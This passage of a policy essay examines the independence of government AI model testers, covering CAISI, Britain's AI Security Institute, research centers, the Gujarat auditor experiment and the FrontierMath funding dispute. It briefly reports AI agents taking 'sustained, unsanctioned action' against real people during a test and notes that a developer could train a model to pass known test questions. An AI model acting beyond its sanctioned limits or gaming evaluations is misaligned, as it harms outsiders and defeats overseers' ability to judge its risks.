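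It has also continued to publish guidance. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The halt therefore seems to have applied mainly to findings about American models. The public can still read about the weaknesses of Chinese products, while the government keeps its findings about American ones private.

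That pattern suits American developers, but nothing in these accounts shows that they asked for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week before the Journal's story. A developer might want a capable federal tester because a government evaluation can reassure customers, or because it would rather deal with one expert office than with many state regulators. OpenAI's support is evidence that it didn't want the center closed, but it doesn't show how the company would react to a damaging report.

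The legal protection against political interference also weakened that autumn. On October 19 a group of scientific and statistical organizations wrote to Lutnick about changes to the Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy. According to Stringer (2026), in *NCME Signs Scientific Integrity Letter*, the department had removed a ban on political interference in federal data and explicit protection for whistleblowers who report problems with scientific integrity. The organizations were mainly worried about the census and economic statistics. But the policy is a departmental order and NIST is part of the department, so a CAISSI scientist who thought an official had altered her findings would probably have less protection too.

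### The June executive order and the secret framework

An earlier draft of the June executive order would reportedly have given the government 90 days with a model before its wider release, instead of up to 30. Some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's reporting.

An official told Stanciuc (2026) that the White House had completed the testing framework by its August deadline (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the White House didn't publish the text, outsiders couldn't check what a developer had to do to take part, or what happened if a model did badly. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order also gives no public criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive new models early. A developer's competitors and customers might care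 a great deal about who those partners are.

Classified tests do help protect neutrality. A company can't train its model to pass questions it has never seen or publicly dispute a score it doesn't know. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If he rarely shares them, developers have little chance to dispute each result with the testers.

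The disadvantage is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it treated a favored company gently. The process may protect the testers from developers' complaints but not from pressure by senior officials. An executive who could call the White House to seek a better outcome would have no reason to approach the testers.

### Should the center report to the White House?

On October 12 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (summarized in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce Department official had said that Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If that is right,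 Cairncross was already helping to run it when he and others told it to stop publishing.

An informal reporting arrangement like the one former officials described in November is hard to examine from outside, because it may leave no order that Congress can read and no clearly responsible official. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had also become the administration's AI czar in October, to coordinate federal work on AI.

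Critics fear the move will politicize the center's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public. Such experts could still give the White House their results, but would need enough independence from it to reach findings it didn't like.

Defenders of the move hope it would bring the center prominence and money, which would matter to such a small office with no permanent leader. If a test found that a new model could help terrorists, a White House official might reach the company's chief executive that afternoon, while a NIST scientist might spend a week writing memos. A larger budget would also reduce the center's need for free help from developers.

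Those benefits mostly concern influence. Reporting to the White House could make a center more effective in an emergency but also less free to publish, and both effects would give the administration a reason to want that arrangement.

The administration's relations with the companies make this worse. It tried to ban Anthropic from the government in February, and in September it asked the leading developers to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. It hasn't explained how it will check whether they do. Officials who control the testers could be too harsh on a company they are fighting and too lenient with one whose help they want. A bad result for Claude during the dispute with Anthropic would have been hard to interpret, even if every scientist involved had followed section 208.

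### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a similar in-government tester with a much better publishing record. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it too depends on companies to supply unreleased models voluntarily. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year.

AISI has used that money partly to hire people from the companies it tests. Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Britain could not have hired either of them if it had barred people who had worked for a developer. British civil servants must declare conflicts of interest and may need permission to take certain jobs after they leave. These duties are mostly terms of employment, so Britain relies less on criminal law than the United States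 does.

AISI's agreements create some of the same tensions as CAISI's. Microsoft announced new agreements with both institutes on the same day. In 2025 the British government also signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that combined work on AI security with hopes of using the companies' technology in public services. A department that wants investment and software from a developer has a reason to discourage its testers from criticizing that developer, and no organizational conflict-of-interest rule like the FAR's governs the relationship.

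Even so, AISI publishes findings about named American models. On April 13, 2026, it released an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which it found was better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The dangers of this kind of model reportedly led the White House to silence CAISSI two months later. Anthropic may not have minded the finding, since it was itself warning people about the model and some customers might take the result as a recommendation.

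In an August report, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity test. The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), and the institute changed its testing procedures as a result. AISI could have told only the companies. By publishing, it admitted a failure of its own controls and risked annoying two developers whose cooperation it needs.

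Britain's experience suggests that an in-government institute can report unwelcome facts even if it relies on voluntary access and employs former industry staff. Money probably helps, and so does a government that allows publication. But AISI's position is fragile because the most important companies it tests are American. In September 2026 the United States asked to test new models first. If developers agree, AISI may get new models later and have less time to examine them before public release, and its voluntary agreements give it little power to object.

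## Which safeguards would make testing more independent, and what evidence is there for them?

The best evidence on safeguards concerns who chooses and pays the tester. When an experiment in India stopped polluting factories from choosing and paying their own testers and added repeat checks, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI testing, where developers can also refuse to be tested, which the factories could not legally do. Most of the contract terms that would protect a research center would also protect an institute within government.

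### Should the tester be at arm's length from the government?

The main argument for using a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is that it can hire better people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new center to evaluate models and develop standards. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that cap. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service and hire faster. It can also let researchers publish, which many companies don't allow. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) also lists recruiting and keeping experts among the presumed benefits.

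Part of this argument counts against independence, though. According to the proposal, top researchers may own shares in private companies, which complicates hiring them into government. This is largely because section 208 can bar them from testing those companies' models. An FFRDC could hire these researchers more easily, but they would still own shares in companies whose models they might test.

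A second argument is that distance from the government protects testers from political pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favors mostly private auditors under public supervision, partly so that no single institution controls the oversight of AI. According to Fortune (2026), the paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the body that licenses evaluators may also need protection from political shifts and government salary caps.

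Neither paper is about FFRDCs in particular, and the argument is weaker for a center with one main federal customer. The NRC's separate center lost its main job when the NRC, its sponsor, stopped the Yucca Mountain review. The proposal for a National AI Laboratory is meant to serve the administration's agenda, as its title suggests.

The Federation has also published a plan for doing the testing within government. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would enlarge the Commerce Department's existing center into a "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus setup costs. The memo mostly argues that the government needs more capacity. The argument that public employees would be more independent is a legal one, since the ethics statutes apply to them directly and their employer has no parent organization with other customers.

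*Frontier AI Auditing* replies that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. This is partly a problem for independence too, because a tester who doesn't understand a model well will have to rely on the developer's explanations, even if she owns no shares in the developer.

Expanding CAISI and creating a new center could cost about the same, since the Federation of American Scientists compares a full-sized National AI Laboratory to the Software Engineering Institute, which spends about $130 million a year. The proposal also treats the two plans as complementary, with a larger CAISI overseeing the new center. That would help meet the requirement that a sponsor be able to judge its center's work. However, a new center would take about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

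Using existing defense FFRDCs would be quicker, since they already have contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists compares its plan to use them to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use, because federal agencies would still make the final decision. The comparison is awkward because a cloud company normally hires and pays its own FedRAMP assessor, and a similar arrangement in Gujarat worked very badly.

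### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant has chosen and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

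Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
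2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, and averaged the results.

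When plants chose and paid their own auditors, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. A new system in which plants no longer chose or paid their auditors reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself.

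The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The changes may well depend on each other. With repeat checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment alone wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. The researchers found some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They warned that their findings might not apply to other industries.

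AI testing would probably be different. A second team can measure the same pollutant with the same kind of instrument, but how dangerous a model looks depends on how skillfully the testers question it, so two honest teams may disagree. AI also has fewer testers to choose from. Forty-two audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, while *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. The reduction in pollution is the result least likely to carry over, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model.

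The experiment is still a strong reason to avoid strategic partnership projects for safety tests, because in those projects the developer chooses and pays the laboratory, as the plants did in Gujarat. When CAISSI orders and pays for the test, the developer no longer does either. CAISSI could then add the repeat checks, for example by having a second laboratory redo one test in five without warning the first. If each repeat cost as much as the original, this would add about 20 percent to the testing budget.

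### The dispute over FrontierMath

A developer's money can damage trust in a test even if the score is right. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for the previous best. Until that day, nobody had publicly disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong that helped start the dispute over the funding in January 2025.

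Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract let Epoch tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know. The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted the group had made mistakes.

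None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch, which created the benchmark, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the reserved problems.

Epoch AI agreed to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for the 50 reserved problems. It also kept the right to publish evaluations of any company's model. A safety tester would need to keep the questions secret as well. If a developer knew which questions about nerve agents the tester would ask, it could train its model to refuse those without addressing the rest of the model's dangerous knowledge.

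### Proposed standards for AI auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organizations formed in December 2025, has issued its first standard, AEF-1. RAND, which runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), is a founding member of the forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard's main conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to ask a model whatever they like, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

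*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors also avoid relying on any one client for too much of their income. In other kinds of auditing, the threshold is typically 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but an AI auditor might need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. The paper proposes replacing the arrangement in which companies choose and pay their own auditors, but doesn't recommend a specific alternative because there is little evidence. The Gujarat experiment is one of the few studies it cites on this question.

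*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade. A second team under the same management ranks slightly higher, followed by a separate organization that the audited company pays. The highest grade goes to an auditor that has an enforceable right of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. CAISSI lacks only the enforceable right of access, as does a national laboratory that tests a model on CAISSI's orders.

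The same paper also describes a technical kind of independence that conflict-of-interest rules do not cover. Evaluators often use one AI model to score another's answers, and if both come from the same company, they may miss the same faults. Suppose the tested model and the scoring model each miss 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 5.5 percent. A laboratory could reduce this risk cheaply by scoring with a different company's model.

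### Keeping developers' money out

Barring both a center's operator and its parent organization from taking developer money would probably do the most for the center's independence. The sponsor could apply the ban during the test and for a year or two before and after it. Unlike firewalls and recusals, the ban would remove the organization's own interest in pleasing the developer.

Barring a center from testing if its parent university takes any AI company's money would also exclude the most expertise, because few large research universities would give up that money so that a center they run could do a few tests. A narrower ban would cover only the developer whose model is being tested. A laboratory whose parent works with OpenAI could test Claude but not ChatGPT. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a sponsor with several laboratories might be able to cover them all.

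CAISSI could adopt a similar rule by barring developers from funding its testers or donating computing credits, but it would then need a larger budget.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring developers to pay fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would select and pay the evaluators, so developers would not choose who tests their products. Neither developers nor evaluators would help run the fund. Pharmaceutical companies already pay fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. A fund like this could pay a national laboratory or CAISI as easily as a private evaluator, but Congress would have to create it.

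A voluntary fund would be much less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still depends on the company for more.

### Separating staff, and limiting shares and job moves

Separating a center's testers from the staff who manage its partnerships would reduce leaks of test questions. It would also let an evaluator criticize a model without endangering her research project. The sponsor should also give the testing team its own budget, or the partnership staff could still pressure it through the center's management.

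This safeguard is a small burden for a laboratory with thousands of employees, provided the testers can still buy access to commercial models and practice using them. CAISI could adopt it too, but would find it harder because it is a small office that also serves as industry's main contact in the government.

Testers can also become too close to a company they visit often. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating these evaluators and warns that a developer's control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. Rotation sacrifices some expertise, since each new evaluator has to learn how the company's systems work.

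Limits on shareholdings address personal conflicts of interest. An FFRDC's contract could bar staff from testing models made by companies in which they or their immediate family own shares. This would bring the center closer to the federal standard, though without the threat of prison. The federal rules already apply to CAISI's staff.

A ban on owning shares in AI companies would exclude many of the best evaluators, and former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and requiring other team members to disclose theirs. Similarly, people who have recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

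It is harder to stop an evaluator from going easy on a company she hopes to join. A center could make its staff wait a year before working for a developer they have tested, but this would deter the people it wants to recruit. California law generally voids agreements that stop people from taking a new job, which would complicate such a rule at Livermore or Lawrence Berkeley. For CAISI, a general ban of this kind would probably require a change in federal law.

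### A right to publish, and a public register

A right to publish after a fixed review period would prevent a developer from suppressing a bad result. Thirty days would be reasonable, since the Energy Department's 2019 standard cooperative research and development agreement gave partners that long to object. The developer could ask the laboratory to remove trade secrets, and the government could remove classified information or instructions that would help an attacker, but neither could block publication of the rest.

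Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. A laboratory could publish such a statement even when most of its evidence was secret. For example, if it found that a model could help attack a substation, it could name the model and report the attacks' success rate without describing how they were done.

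A tester that insists on publishing its findings would probably get less access to models, because a developer might not lend it one before release. Britain's AISI publishes findings about named American models and still receives early access, so the loss may be modest.

CAISI could put the same right into its agreements with developers, but those agreements wouldn't bind the White House, which has already halted CAISI's reports on American models. An FFRDC has a similar problem with its sponsoring agency. Their agreement could commit the agency to the 30-day limit, so an official who wanted to suppress a report would have to get around a contract. Only a law could protect CAISI or an FFRDC from an administration determined to suppress their reports.

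A public register of agreements would be the cheapest safeguard. It should list each center's contracts with AI companies, the sums involved, any free models or computing credits, and the publication terms. It should also cover the parent organization's contracts. Sponsors have missed conflicts that were already in a center's files, and a register would let journalists and rival companies look for conflicts too. For classified work, it could record only that an agreement exists.

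Epoch AI now publishes a list of its funders with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The list lets readers take Epoch's dependence on that money into account, though it doesn't reduce it. Without needing a new law, CAISI could start by publishing its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after removing any trade secrets.

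### Access guaranteed by law

A contract between a sponsor and a laboratory cannot force a developer to hand over a model. The terms on money, staff and publication could even make a developer less willing to cooperate, so they would work much better alongside a legal right of access to models.

Lawmakers have begun to adopt or propose such safeguards, although mostly for private auditors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, starting in 2028 an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risks by financially independent auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 to officially recognize independent evaluators, but it doesn't require developers to use them. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months by organizations licensed through the Commerce Department. Fortune reported that a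 European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access.

A right of access would help an FFRDC and CAISI equally, if the law named both. But they might lose some of the access they have now, because a company under legal compulsion might provide only the minimum and stop volunteering model versions without safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over what a company must provide.

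They would also let an evaluator formally report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't pass a test by withholding information. A laboratory or CAISI could adopt that practice without waiting for Congress.

Limited evidence suggests that access matters this much. Adan and colleagues rated the independence of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or access to models were rated partially independent at most. The sample is small, and the ratings are the researchers' own judgments. Still, CAISSI and the national laboratories are in a similar position when they test unreleased models, because they can design their own tests but need the developer's permission to run them.
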